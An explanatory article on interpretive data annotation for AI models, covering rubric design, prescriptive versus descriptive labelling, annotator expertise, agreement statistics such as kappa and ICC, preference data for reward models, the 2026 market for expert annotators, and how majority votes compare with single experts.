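# Interpretive data annotation and the effect of annotator expertise on data quality

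## What annotation, interpretation and expertise mean

Data annotation is attaching labels, ratings, comparisons or written judgements to data so that developers can use it to train or test machine learning models. Annotators may be crowdworkers, who sign up on an online platform for short paid tasks, usually without anyone checking what they know about the subject. They may also be students, company staff, or professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Much of the work used to involve naming what a picture or sentence contained, but a growing share now involves judging quality, such as whether a medical answer is safe.

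To score a model, or another annotator, researchers need some label to count as correct. This is the reference label. Much of the literature calls it the gold standard or ground truth, although in most datasets it records what some earlier person decided, and earlier people make mistakes. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, collected published estimates of wrong labels in widely used datasets. They range from about 6% in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, to as much as 30% in GoEmotions, a collection of text labelled for emotion. (The estimates come from separate audits, so they make a poor ranking.)

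Klie and colleagues separate annotation in the strict sense from evaluation, in which people compare or assess finished texts. For chatbots, a wider definition that includes evaluation is more useful, because the same judgement of a reply can be used in a training set or a test score.

### One reply, four tasks

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates ways of grading medical replies with an exchange from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 synthetic health conversations with grading criteria that clinicians wrote. A user asks a chatbot "which postpartum depression meds can i buy". The chatbot answers that there are many options, recommends speaking to a GP, midwife or health visitor, lists symptoms to watch for, and mentions self-help, talking therapy and antidepressants.

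An annotator might first have to tag the reply's topic from a fixed list. If the list includes both "mental health" and "pregnancy and childbirth", the annotator will hesitate, but one line of guidance (tag the illness, not the life stage) is enough to settle the choice. Almost anyone who reads English can then do the task.

Marking the medical claims in the reply is harder. The statement that many medications exist is plainly a claim, but it is less clear whether the advice to see a GP is one too. If the reply makes treatment depend on severity, annotators must also decide whether that condition belongs inside the marked span. Longer guidelines can define such boundaries, but annotators will still meet sentences that nobody foresaw.

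An annotator might then have to compare the first reply with a second, which names two antidepressants and explains that both need a prescription. The second reply comes closer to answering the question, but the first is harder to misuse. Instructions for this kind of preference comparison may tell annotators to choose the more helpful and the safer answer, and here those two aims favor different replies. Unless the instructions also say which aim matters more, the annotator has to decide.

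A rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an output, breaks that judgement into pieces. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on clinical decision support, uses typical rules. Each criterion is pass or fail and carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful content. The score is the sum of points for the criteria the reply meets, divided by the sum of all the positive points, then clipped to between 0 and 1. Suppose the positive criteria are worth 8, 7 and 5 points, and mentioning a wrong medication carries −5. A reply that meets the first two but mentions a wrong medication scores (15 − 5) / 20, or 0.5.

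Scoring with a rubric is mechanical, but someone has to decide what the rubric includes and how much each item weighs. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians compared three to five AI-written notes on the same patient encounter and picked the best and the worst by overall judgement before writing any criteria. The researchers accepted a rubric only if every score for the preferred note was higher than every score for the worst one, so the rubric's authority comes from a judgement the clinician had made without it.

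### Where the written instructions run out

An annotation task is interpretive when its written instructions do not settle the answer, so the annotator must judge what an item means or how good it is. Tasks can be more or less interpretive, depending on both the instructions and the items. For example, topic tagging can become interpretive if the list of topics is poorly defined.

"Complete" is a common rubric criterion, but DeLucia and colleagues found several definitions of it in work on medical question answering. In some studies, a reply is complete if it covers what a reference answer covers. In another, it has to address every part of the patient's question, and the postpartum reply arguably fails that standard because it never explains what the patient can buy. DeLucia and colleagues' own definition is based on harm, so a reply is incomplete if a patient might do something dangerous,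 or put off treatment they need, because of what it leaves out. A guideline can specify one of these definitions, but under the harm definition the annotator still has to imagine what a reader of this reply might do next, which no list of rules covers.

Refining the wording of criteria helps only so far. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians over 11 rounds of review, discussion and scoring to refine the 22 criteria in *SAFE-Teen*, a test of chatbot safety in simulated conversations with adolescents. Clinicians then compared their own ratings of 30 conversations with those of a language model that applied the same rubric. Most of the disagreement was about whether a criterion applied to the conversation at all. Even when a criterion on suicide risk is clear about what a chatbot should do, an annotator still has to decide whether a teenager's vague remark is a sign of that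 risk.

The gap also varies within a single form. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI triage tools for patients, two clinicians gave scores from 1 to 6 on 13 dimensions. They gave exactly the same score 90% of the time for medical jargon, 37.5% for the safety of the triage advice and 25% for the accuracy of the diagnosis. Agreement was also low on linguistic dimensions, at 40% for fluency and 30% for coherence. The clinicians probably agreed more on jargon because a rater can point to the offending word.

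Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tried to measure how much of a rubric calls for such judgement. They had three language models classify HealthBench criteria as factual, procedural or normative, where normative criteria concern what a reply ought to do. By majority vote, about 70% were normative. The individual models' shares ranged from 71% to 91%, so the classification itself required some interpretation.

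### Our rule or your view

When instructions leave room for interpretation, a project can try to remove that room or make use of it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach prescriptive annotation and the second descriptive annotation. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text.) In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines, whether or not they agree with it. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs labels of this kind. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, and the project treats the spread of answers as the finding, much as a survey does.

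They tested the effect of this choice by recruiting 60 crowdworkers in the UK, splitting them at random into three groups of 20, and having every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They deliberately chose hard posts, on which earlier annotators had split two to one. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. A control group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition. Average agreement between annotators was 94% in the prescriptive group, 74% in the descriptive group and 73% in the control group. The definition alone had no measurable effect on agreement, as annotators fell back on their own views. The detailed guidelines made the crowdworkers' labels more consistent.

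The meaning of "accuracy" depends on the type of guidelines. Under prescriptive guidelines, a label is accurate if it follows the rule, which is close to Klie and colleagues' definition. If two annotators disagree, either one of them has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and either problem should be fixed. Knowing which rule each annotator had in mind helps to identify the problem. Most projects don't keep this information, and *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record the guideline they relied on next to each label.

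Under descriptive instructions, a label is accurate if it honestly reports what the annotator thinks, so two annotators can disagree and both be accurate. An accidental click looks the same in the data as a sincere minority opinion, and a majority vote discards both. Descriptive instructions also change who is qualified to annotate. If a project wants to know whether new mothers find the postpartum reply cold, a psychiatrist's rating is no more accurate than a patient's, and a psychiatrist who is not a new mother is outside the population the project is asking about.

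Medical safety fits neither policy comfortably, because labels must also reflect what happens to patients who follow the advice. If a guideline counted every reply that recommends seeing a doctor as safe, an annotator could apply it perfectly and still pass a reply that recommends a dangerous dose first and then a doctor's visit. For tasks like this one, the guideline writers' knowledge matters at least as much as the annotators'.

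*From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "descriptive" in nearly the reverse of the sense above, where descriptive annotation invites a personal view. It borrows a distinction from qualitative social research, in which "descriptive" coding stays as close as possible to what a text contains and "interpretive" coding adds the coder's own understanding of it.

### Four things called expertise

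Annotators can draw on four kinds of knowledge to judge whether the postpartum reply is safe. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject matter from professional training or practice. A psychiatrist or pharmacist, for example, knows which antidepressants need a prescription and which call for care during breastfeeding. Task experience comes from doing the annotation work. Someone who has graded thousands of replies on the same rubric knows, for instance, that on this project a vague "talk to your doctor" does not earn the referral point. This knowledge requires no medical training, and a psychiatrist new to the project lacks it. Language competence lets an annotator notice that "buy" in the question probably means "buy without a prescription". Lived experience of postpartum depression may help an annotator see how the reply would strike a person who has it now.

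Published work uses "expert" and "expertise" for all of these. Mock and colleagues use "clinician expertise" in the professional sense. The clinicians they hired through an open call needed a licence and direct experience of providing mental health care to adolescents. In research on abusive language, which has no licensing board, the word comes closer to meaning task experience. Röttger and colleagues cite one 2021 dataset of online abuse as an example both of hiring annotators with "task-relevant experience" and of "expert-driven" settling of disagreements. They also describe projects that recruited feminist activists to label hate speech and women journalists to label harassment aimed at them. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, extends "expertise" to this too by including interpretive perspective alongside factual knowledge.

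*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how NLP papers report on their annotators, provides the clearest evidence of this confusion. It recorded language proficiency and training separately from expertise, which is more careful than most. Yet its top grade of expertise includes doctors, lawyers, trained linguists, and NLP researchers who annotate linguistic phenomena. A linguist has domain expertise when annotating grammar but only language competence when annotating a medical reply. When two of the auditors independently graded the expertise in the same annotation task, they chose the same grade only 52% of the time. The team attributes this largely to how loosely the papers describe their annotators. Across 2,667 annotation tasks in papers from 2018 to 2025, 87% came with some information on expertise, 24% on language proficiency and 19% on training.

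A study that compares experts with non-experts may unintentionally compare groups that differ in other ways too. For example, the doctors in a study may be native speakers while the crowdworkers are second-language readers, or the doctors may have had an hour of training while the crowdworkers had a paragraph of instructions. Nobody can then tell which of these factors produced a real difference in label quality.

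### Measuring agreement

When there is no independent reference label, researchers usually check annotation by having several people label the same items and measuring how often their labels match, which is called inter-annotator agreement. The raw percentage overstates annotators' reliability when one label is common, because two people who both say "safe" most of the time will often match by chance.

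Cohen's kappa corrects for that when two annotators assign categories. With P_o for the observed agreement and P_e for the agreement that chance alone would produce,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Suppose two annotators judge 100 chatbot replies:

| | B: safe | B: unsafe | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A: unsafe | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total for B | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 80 of the 100 replies, 70 safe and 10 unsafe, so observed agreement is P_o = 0.80. Each says "safe" 80% of the time. If they did so regardless of the replies' content, both would say "safe" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of them and both "unsafe" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is P_e = 0.68. Then κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, which means the annotators achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. If they had agreed on 40 safe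 and 40 unsafe replies, with the same 20 disagreements, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to larger groups of annotators. In the hate-speech experiment, the descriptive group's 74% agreement corresponds to a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.20, compared with 0.78 in the prescriptive group.

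Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead. With D_o for the disagreement between the annotators' labels and D_e for the amount that chance alone would produce, the formula is α = 1 − D_o / D_e. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and on a rating scale it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. With two annotators, plain categories and no missing labels, alpha is very nearly equivalent to Cohen's kappa, though James describes them as fully equivalent. Alpha comes to 0.378 in the example above because it pools the two annotators' labels and adjusts for sample size.

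Both measures give odd results when a label is very rare. Kunilovskaya and colleagues checked whether papers gave their annotators' country of birth. Their coders agreed 89% of the time, but alpha was −0.05, because hardly any papers gave it and nearly all the agreement was that it was missing.

For scores on a continuous scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or random error. If the variance between items is 3, the variance between raters is 0.5 and the remaining error is 1.5, a single rater's ICC is 3 / (3 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 0.6. The average of several raters has a higher ICC than a single rater, so readers need to check which one a study reports. Some versions of the ICC also ignore constant differences between raters,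 such as one rater always being a point stricter than the others, while other versions count them. Borgohain and Mariathas also use "ICC" for the share of variation that comes from the physicians themselves. In that usage, a low ICC means that the physicians were about equally strict, not that they disagreed.

When annotators mark spans of text, there is no fixed list of items to agree on, so agreement can be measured with F1 instead. With annotator A's spans as the reference, precision is the share of B's spans that match one of A's, recall is the share of A's spans that B found, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If A marks 8 claims, B marks 10 and 6 match, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67. F1 is the same whichever annotator is the reference. Under exact matching, a span that is one word too long counts as a miss, so a low F1 may reflect differences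 over boundaries more than disagreement about content. Researchers also use F1 to score a model's labels against reference labels, so an F1 reported in a paper may measure either annotator agreement or model performance.

### Why high agreement does not prove correctness

All of these numbers measure reliability, meaning whether annotators give consistent labels. Validity is whether the labels capture what they are supposed to capture, and Klie and colleagues call reliability necessary but not sufficient for it. If 15 of the 70 replies that both annotators called safe leave out the same dangerous drug interaction, which neither annotator has heard of, kappa is still 0.375. It would be the same if 50 of them did. A mistake that annotators share is a systematic error, and agreement measures treat it the same as a shared correct label. The imaginary guideline that passes any reply with a referral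 to a doctor would probably produce a kappa near 1.

Low agreement is weak evidence of poor annotation, because it can come from ambiguous items as well as careless annotators. Under descriptive instructions, it can also come from the variety of opinion that the project set out to collect.

Annotators can agree on a correct verdict for different reasons. DeLucia and colleagues describe a reply about lifting weights during pregnancy that a clinician and a language model both judged incomplete. The clinician said it needed a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen. The model's explanation instead listed advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Across all the replies that clinicians and models both marked incomplete, their reasons identified the same core omission in 25% of cases, overlapped partly in 45% and had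 nothing in common in 30%. These percentages are rough because GPT-5 Mini, one of the three models that had judged the replies, also did the matching, and two clinicians might agree more often than a clinician and a model. But a table of verdicts would have recorded all these cases as agreement. Anyone who revised the replies using the model's reasons would often have added material the clinician thought unnecessary without fixing the dangerous omission.

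## How annotation moved from tagging to judgement

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for very small jobs, in 2005, and machine learning researchers soon began buying labels there. ImageNet is the best-known result. Its makers gathered candidate photographs from the web for each noun on a long list, showed them to crowdworkers in batches next to a definition, and asked which ones contained the object. Several people checked each photograph, and their votes decided the label. Text projects adopted the same approach for tasks such as marking film reviews as positive or negative, or highlighting every company name in a news story.

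Most of these jobs required workers only to see, read and apply a short definition. Some required more knowledge. ImageNet, for example, includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and few people can tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier. Even then, there was a right answer that somebody could look up, and workers did not have to judge whether a photograph was any good.

### Choosing the better reply

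Such labels are less useful for training a chatbot, because a question like the postpartum one has many acceptable replies. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that it described in early 2022. They wrote good replies to prompts for the model to imitate, and they ranked between four and nine model-written replies to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI split each ranking into preference comparisons, so four replies gave six pairs and nine gave 36. It chose the contractors by a screening test rather than by profession, and the test covered matters such as how they handled sensitive content.

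OpenAI then trained a reward model on the comparisons, so that software could score new replies without a person reading each one. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the formula that developers commonly use for this. If x is the prompt, y₁ and y₀ are two replies and r is the reward model's score, the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₀ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

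Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to the postpartum reply that names two antidepressants and 0.5 to the one that recommends seeing a GP. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer the antidepressant reply about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until predictions like this fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly, while keeping it close to the model they started from.

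The formula uses only the annotator's choice of reply. One annotator may choose the antidepressant reply because it answers the question and another because it is better written, but both choices produce the same data.

### When the principles conflict

OpenAI asked its contractors to look for replies that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Because these aims can clash, it also told them which to put first, and this changed between stages of work on the same model. During training data collection, helpfulness came first, which favors the reply that names antidepressants. In the final evaluation, truthfulness and harmlessness came first, which probably favors the reply that recommends a GP.

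Annotators often have limited guidance on which output is better. Buyl and colleagues call the latitude this gives them "alignment discretion". They borrow the idea from legal philosophy, where Ronald Dworkin distinguished rules, which either apply to a case or do not, from principles, which must be weighed against one another. A judge has to exercise discretion when two principles conflict or when no principle covers the case. An annotator is in a similar position when one reply is kinder and the other is more accurate.

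In one example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating, and an annotator must choose among three replies using three principles: be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce patients' anxiety. The first reply sends the user to a doctor at once and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumor. The second also recommends a doctor but adds that the doctor will soon have the user feeling better. The third promises that the user is healthy and just needs sleep. An annotator who cares most about anxiety might choose the third, while one who cares most about referral could choose either of the others. Both could defend their choice with a principle on the list.

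Annotation lacks some of the safeguards that courts have. Judges usually give reasons, higher courts can review those reasons, and precedents build up slowly enough for people to notice mistakes. A preference comparison leaves no reasons to review. Each comparison matters far less than a court ruling, but thousands of them together shape a model that may then reproduce those preferences in millions of conversations.

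Buyl and colleagues tried to measure this discretion in two public collections of safety comparisons, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each principle, they identified the reply it would favor if it were the only one. They then compared these preferences with the annotators' choices to estimate how much discretion annotators had, which principles took priority when two conflicted, and how often annotators went against the principles arbitrarily. They concluded that the annotators had too much discretion and frequently used it arbitrarily. Reward models trained on the comparisons could closely reproduce the human priorities, but chatbots trained with them did not reliably learn those priorities. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet prioritized the principles quite differently from the human annotators.

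"Arbitrary" is a strong word for some of this discretion, because what looks arbitrary depends on which principles are on the list. If a pharmacist rejects a reply because it overlooks a drug interaction, and no principle mentions drug interactions, a sound professional judgement could look arbitrary. There is also no natural threshold for excessive discretion. The argument that preference data does not show annotators' reasons is stronger, since it follows from how developers collect the data.

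Domain expertise would remove only part of the discretion. In the example of the tired user, a doctor knows how likely a brain tumor is and an untrained annotator probably doesn't. But medical training does not settle how much worry a patient should bear for the sake of full information, and two good doctors might disagree about it.

### Writing the test

By about 2025, AI companies had begun to worry that this kind of grading was reaching its limits. Dzieza (2026), in *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, reports that it had produced chatbots that were good at sounding smart but too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception. A computer can check whether code runs and gives the right output, so models could learn by trial and error. Nobody has an equivalent check for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies set out to create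 one by paying professionals to write down, in detail, what counts as good work. (A Chinese feature on the same workers, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), is a translation of Dzieza's article and not a separate investigation. The title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them".)

Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this work and found that companies had divided it into many steps. Some workers write prompts and rubrics for grading the replies, and others grade those rubrics. Still others use a finished rubric to grade a chatbot's replies, or to write a "golden output", the ideal reply. Some also write out every step that led to the golden output, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, so that a model can imitate the reasoning as well as the result.

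Customers often want only tasks that their models cannot yet do. Workers then have to find a "stumper", a request that makes the model fail, before they can write the rubric. This can be slow, because models that solve advanced physics problems may still fail at transit directions. In the most elaborate projects, teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers pretend to be colleagues at an invented firm and produce a hundred or more documents about a business matter, such as a mining company considering building data centers. Another team uses the documents to write tasks that a model working inside the simulated firm fails, along with new rubrics and golden outputs.

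A psychiatrist doing this work might turn the postpartum question into a harder one in which the user is breastfeeding and already takes another medicine, check that the model gets it wrong, write the reply she would want a patient to receive, and list the points that any good reply must cover. This records far more of her reasons than the earlier task of comparing two replies would. It also gives each of her decisions more influence, because developers can use her list as a rubric to grade thousands of replies, and any criterion she forgets will be missing from all of those grades.

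An ImageNet worker also needed far less knowledge than she does. Someone with no medical training can compare two medical replies, if only by guessing from their tone, but would struggle to invent a realistic case that a model gets wrong. Creative and editorial work has changed in a similar way. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes the work AI companies want from journalists as editorial, including judging whether a text is clear and accurate.

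### What research papers record

The evidence for this history comes mostly from AI companies' own descriptions and from journalism. The audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, published in June 2026, is more systematic but covers only academic research. They searched six major NLP conferences and journals for papers with keywords such as "annotator" or "human evaluation" in the title or abstract. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to read each paper and fill in a form about every annotation task in it. A task was one set of instructions applied to one set of data. They found 2,667 tasks in 1,603 papers. They compare two four-year periods and do not report shares for single years.

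| | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation tasks | 766 | 1,901 |
| *Who annotated* | | |
| Crowdworkers | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| Other named groups, such as students, experts or hired assistants | 32.2% | 53.1% |
| The papers' own authors | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| *Expertise* | | |
| Specialized knowledge relevant to the task | 19.2% | 37.2% |
| Task needs no specialized knowledge | 58.5% | 32.2% |
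| *What annotators did* | | |
| Chose from fixed categories | 33.0% | 33.2% |
| Rated on a scale | 29.9% | 29.0% |
| Compared or ranked items | 11.9% | 13.8% |
| *Training reported* | 12.9% | 21.0% |

These figures show a clear change in who annotates but little change in what annotators do. The share of tasks given to crowdworkers nearly halved, although the number rose from 358 to 476. Tasks with highly expert annotators rose from 147 to 708. Choosing from fixed categories, the closest thing here to traditional tagging, remained a third of the total, and the small increase for comparisons is not statistically significant.

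The evaluation of model outputs grew from 380 tasks to 1,043, but other annotation grew almost as fast, so evaluation's share of all the purposes recorded in the audit went only from 47.1% to 50.5%. That change is not significant either. Academic researchers were already paying people to grade machine translations and summaries well before ChatGPT. The move from tagging to judgement therefore happened mainly in how companies train chatbots.

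Much of the rise in expertise comes from a change in the mix of tasks. Gemini classed far fewer of the later tasks as needing no specialized knowledge. Among tasks that did need it, the share with highly expert annotators rose from 46% to 55%, a much smaller rise than the one in the table. The audit also counts every task that needs no specialized knowledge as having reported information on expertise, which inflates its figure of 87% for tasks with some such information. Without those tasks, the figure is about 78%.

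The grades are also unreliable, whether people or a model assigns them. On 72 tasks that the researchers had labelled by hand, Gemini matched their agreed grade of expertise only 53% of the time and their agreed source of annotators 59% of the time. Random errors would tend to blur a trend, so they probably did not create one this large. A systematic error is harder to rule out, because later papers describe their annotators more fully in several respects, which makes experts easier to recognize.

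Few papers mention training, so readers who learn that lawyers labelled a set of contracts usually cannot tell whether the lawyers also practiced with the guidelines. Papers that evaluate models, for example by having people compare two chatbots, report less on average about recruitment, pay, training and quality control than papers that build datasets.

### The market in 2026

AI companies buy much of their expert annotation through intermediaries that recruit annotators and manage projects. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge AI, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, and Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) also lists Scale AI and Turing. According to Dzieza, about half a dozen AI developers buy this data in bulk, under contracts worth tens of millions of dollars each. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees on its books.

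Mercor has grown especially fast. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, and it switched to training data when AI developers kept asking for professionals. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from November 2025, put its payments to contractors at more than $1.5 million a day. By August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. In November its chief executive, Foody, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier. It now also sells to large companies that want to adapt openly available models to their own work.

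The highest advertised rates are striking. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering that sum to civil rights attorneys, and Mercor has paid poets $150 an hour, according to the interview Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. Ordinary rates are much lower. On December 5, 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates. Its companion page, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, shows how widely platforms differ. For law, medicine and finance work open to people in the US, Surge AI advertised $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. (The category is broad, so these may be quite different jobs.)

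Hourly rates are a poor guide to income because the work comes and goes. Mercor's $4 million a day is about $133 per contractor, less than three hours' pay at the median rate on the job board. Futurism cites a study led by the labor researcher Tim Newman in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year, and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance. The study covers data workers in general, so lawyers and doctors may well be better off. But one worker in the same article had a PhD from an Ivy League university and was on food stamps when she applied to Mercor for a job at $55 an hour.

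Rates can also fall once people have come to rely on them. Dzieza describes Lindsay, a designer in her fifties who was tagging Instagram videos for $21 an hour along with about 5,000 other people. Mercor ended the project and invited them to a new one, which was the same job at $16. Tagging has not disappeared, then, and companies sometimes hire experienced professionals to do it. Fowler, a screenwriter, writes in an essay excerpted by Longreads that four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

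### What high pay does not prove

AI developers can test whether a batch of data improves a model, and they keep buying expert labels, which is some evidence that they find them useful. But they rarely publish the tests, and their spending has other possible explanations, so this market does not prove that expert labels are better.

A rate of $400 an hour for a lawyer partly reflects what lawyers can earn elsewhere. An AI developer may also need a lawyer to write realistic legal problems, which is a different skill from labelling answers more accurately than a layperson. People with demanding careers may be more careful than the average crowdworker, whatever their field. Credentials also help to sell data. Surge AI advertises its Supreme Court litigators and platinum recording artists, and Dzieza found one advertisement for experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor". To separate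 the effect of domain expertise from these other factors, researchers need to give the same items to experts and non-experts and compare their labels with a standard that neither group set.

Working conditions may also cancel some of the benefit of hiring experts. Nearly all the workers Dzieza spoke to had seen demands rise, time limits shrink and pay fall as projects went on. They are not a random sample, and many of the accounts concern one company, so similar complaints may be rarer elsewhere. But several of the practices they describe could directly affect the quality of judgement. Katya, a former journalist who wrote replies and rubrics, did not know whose model she was training or what it was for, which makes it harder to judge what a user would need. Chris, a television writer, said that people who asked managers for guidance might get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the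 words "Use your judgment". Interpretive tasks do require judgement, but managers also threatened to remove people who worked too slowly. Chris began reading the instructions unpaid, with the time-tracking software switched off, so that he would appear faster.

In one case, the expertise a customer received came partly from chatbots. A retail specialist had to write requests for inventory dashboards that a model could not handle. Her time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. Data companies forbid workers to use AI, but she turned off the tracking software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they would fail at it, and then had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

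## What statistical models predict about experts and crowds

A company that finds pharmacists too expensive can put the same question to several crowdworkers and take the most common answer. Whether this works depends on how often each person is right and whether they make the same mistakes. Probability theory gives exact results for simple cases. The examples below use invented accuracies, though experiments have measured real ones using questions with known answers.

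### When votes cancel out mistakes

Suppose that every item has one correct label out of two, that each annotator is right with the same probability p on every item, and that one annotator's mistake makes another's no more likely. Mistakes of this kind are random errors. With an odd number of annotators, n = 2N + 1, the majority is right whenever at most N of them are wrong. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the probability of that as

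q = Σ C(n, i) · p^(n−i) · (1 − p)^i, summed from i = 0 to N,

where i is the number of wrong votes and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i annotators are wrong. For five people who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that nobody is wrong is 0.168, the chance that one person is wrong is 0.360 and the chance that two are wrong is 0.309. These add up to 0.837, so together the five are right 84% of the time.

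A majority vote of three people who are each right 80% of the time is enough to match one expert who is right 85% of the time. Matching the expert takes seven people if each is right 70% of the time, and 27 if each is right 60% of the time. At 50%, no number of people is enough, and below 50%, each extra pair of voters makes the result worse.

Collecting a fixed five votes per item is wasteful, because once three of them agree, the rest cannot change the majority. *Full Characterization of Adaptively Strong Majority Voting in Crowdsourcing* (Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, 2021) analyzes voting that continues until one label leads by a set number of votes. If the required lead is two votes and each person is right 70% of the time, the winning label is right with probability 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84.5%, after an average of about 3.4 votes. On these assumptions, a label from an expert who is right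 85% of the time is worth roughly three and a half times as much as one from a crowdworker who is right 70% of the time, and a project that pays the expert more than that is wasting money.

An equal vote also gives every annotator the same weight, regardless of accuracy. If three annotators are right 65%, 70% and 75% of the time, their majority is right 78.5% of the time, more often than the best of them. At 60%, 70% and 80%, the majority is right only 78.8% of the time, so using the best annotator alone would be better. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, credit the best possible rule for combining votes to a 1981 paper by Nitzan and Paroush. When both labels are equally common, the rule gives each vote a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the annotator's accuracy. An expert at 85% has a weight of 1.73 and a crowdworker at 70% has 0.85,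 so the expert should outweigh two crowdworkers but not three.

Rare labels cause a different problem. Purificato and colleagues proved that, for two labels and annotators who share one error rate below 50%, majority vote is optimal only if the rarer label's share of the items is larger than the error rate. Suppose that 10% of chatbot replies are unsafe and annotators are wrong 30% of the time. If three out of five annotators call a reply unsafe, the probability that it is unsafe is only 21%. Safe replies are so common that more of them get three mistaken votes than unsafe replies get three correct ones. If four of the five call it unsafe, the probability is 59%. A rule that minimized errors would therefore require four votes, although a safety team that worries more about missing unsafe replies than about false alarms might still act on three.

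### When annotators share a blind spot

The formula for q assumes that an annotator is equally likely to be right on every item. Sheng and colleagues call this a simplification, and it fits specialized subjects poorly. Annotators who have never heard of a drug interaction will mostly miss it, no matter how many of them vote.

Suppose that non-experts are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the items and 20% of the time on the rest. A single non-expert is then right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time overall. A majority vote of five is right 94% of the time on the easier items but only 6% on the harder ones, or about 77% overall. Someone who measured the 68% and assumed that errors were random would overestimate the crowd's accuracy.

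| Number of voters | Expected accuracy if all errors are random | Accuracy with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 76% | 74% |
| 5 | 81% | 77% |
| 9 | 87% | 79% |
| 25 | 97% | just under 80% |

Adding more votes cannot raise this crowd's accuracy above 80%. As a crowd grows, its vote settles on the answer its members give most often, so its accuracy approaches the share of items on which that answer is correct. One expert who is 85% accurate therefore outperforms any such crowd, however large. But if the blind spot covered a tenth of the items instead of a fifth, five non-experts would reach 85% and match the expert.

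Experts can also make the same mistakes as each other. If three experts were each right 85% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. But doctors who had all learned the same outdated rule would gain little from voting on cases where it applies.

One way to measure shared errors is to ask how many independent voters a group is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics,

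effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) φ),

where k is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between their errors. In the blind-spot example φ is about 0.26, so even an unlimited crowd is worth fewer than four independent voters.

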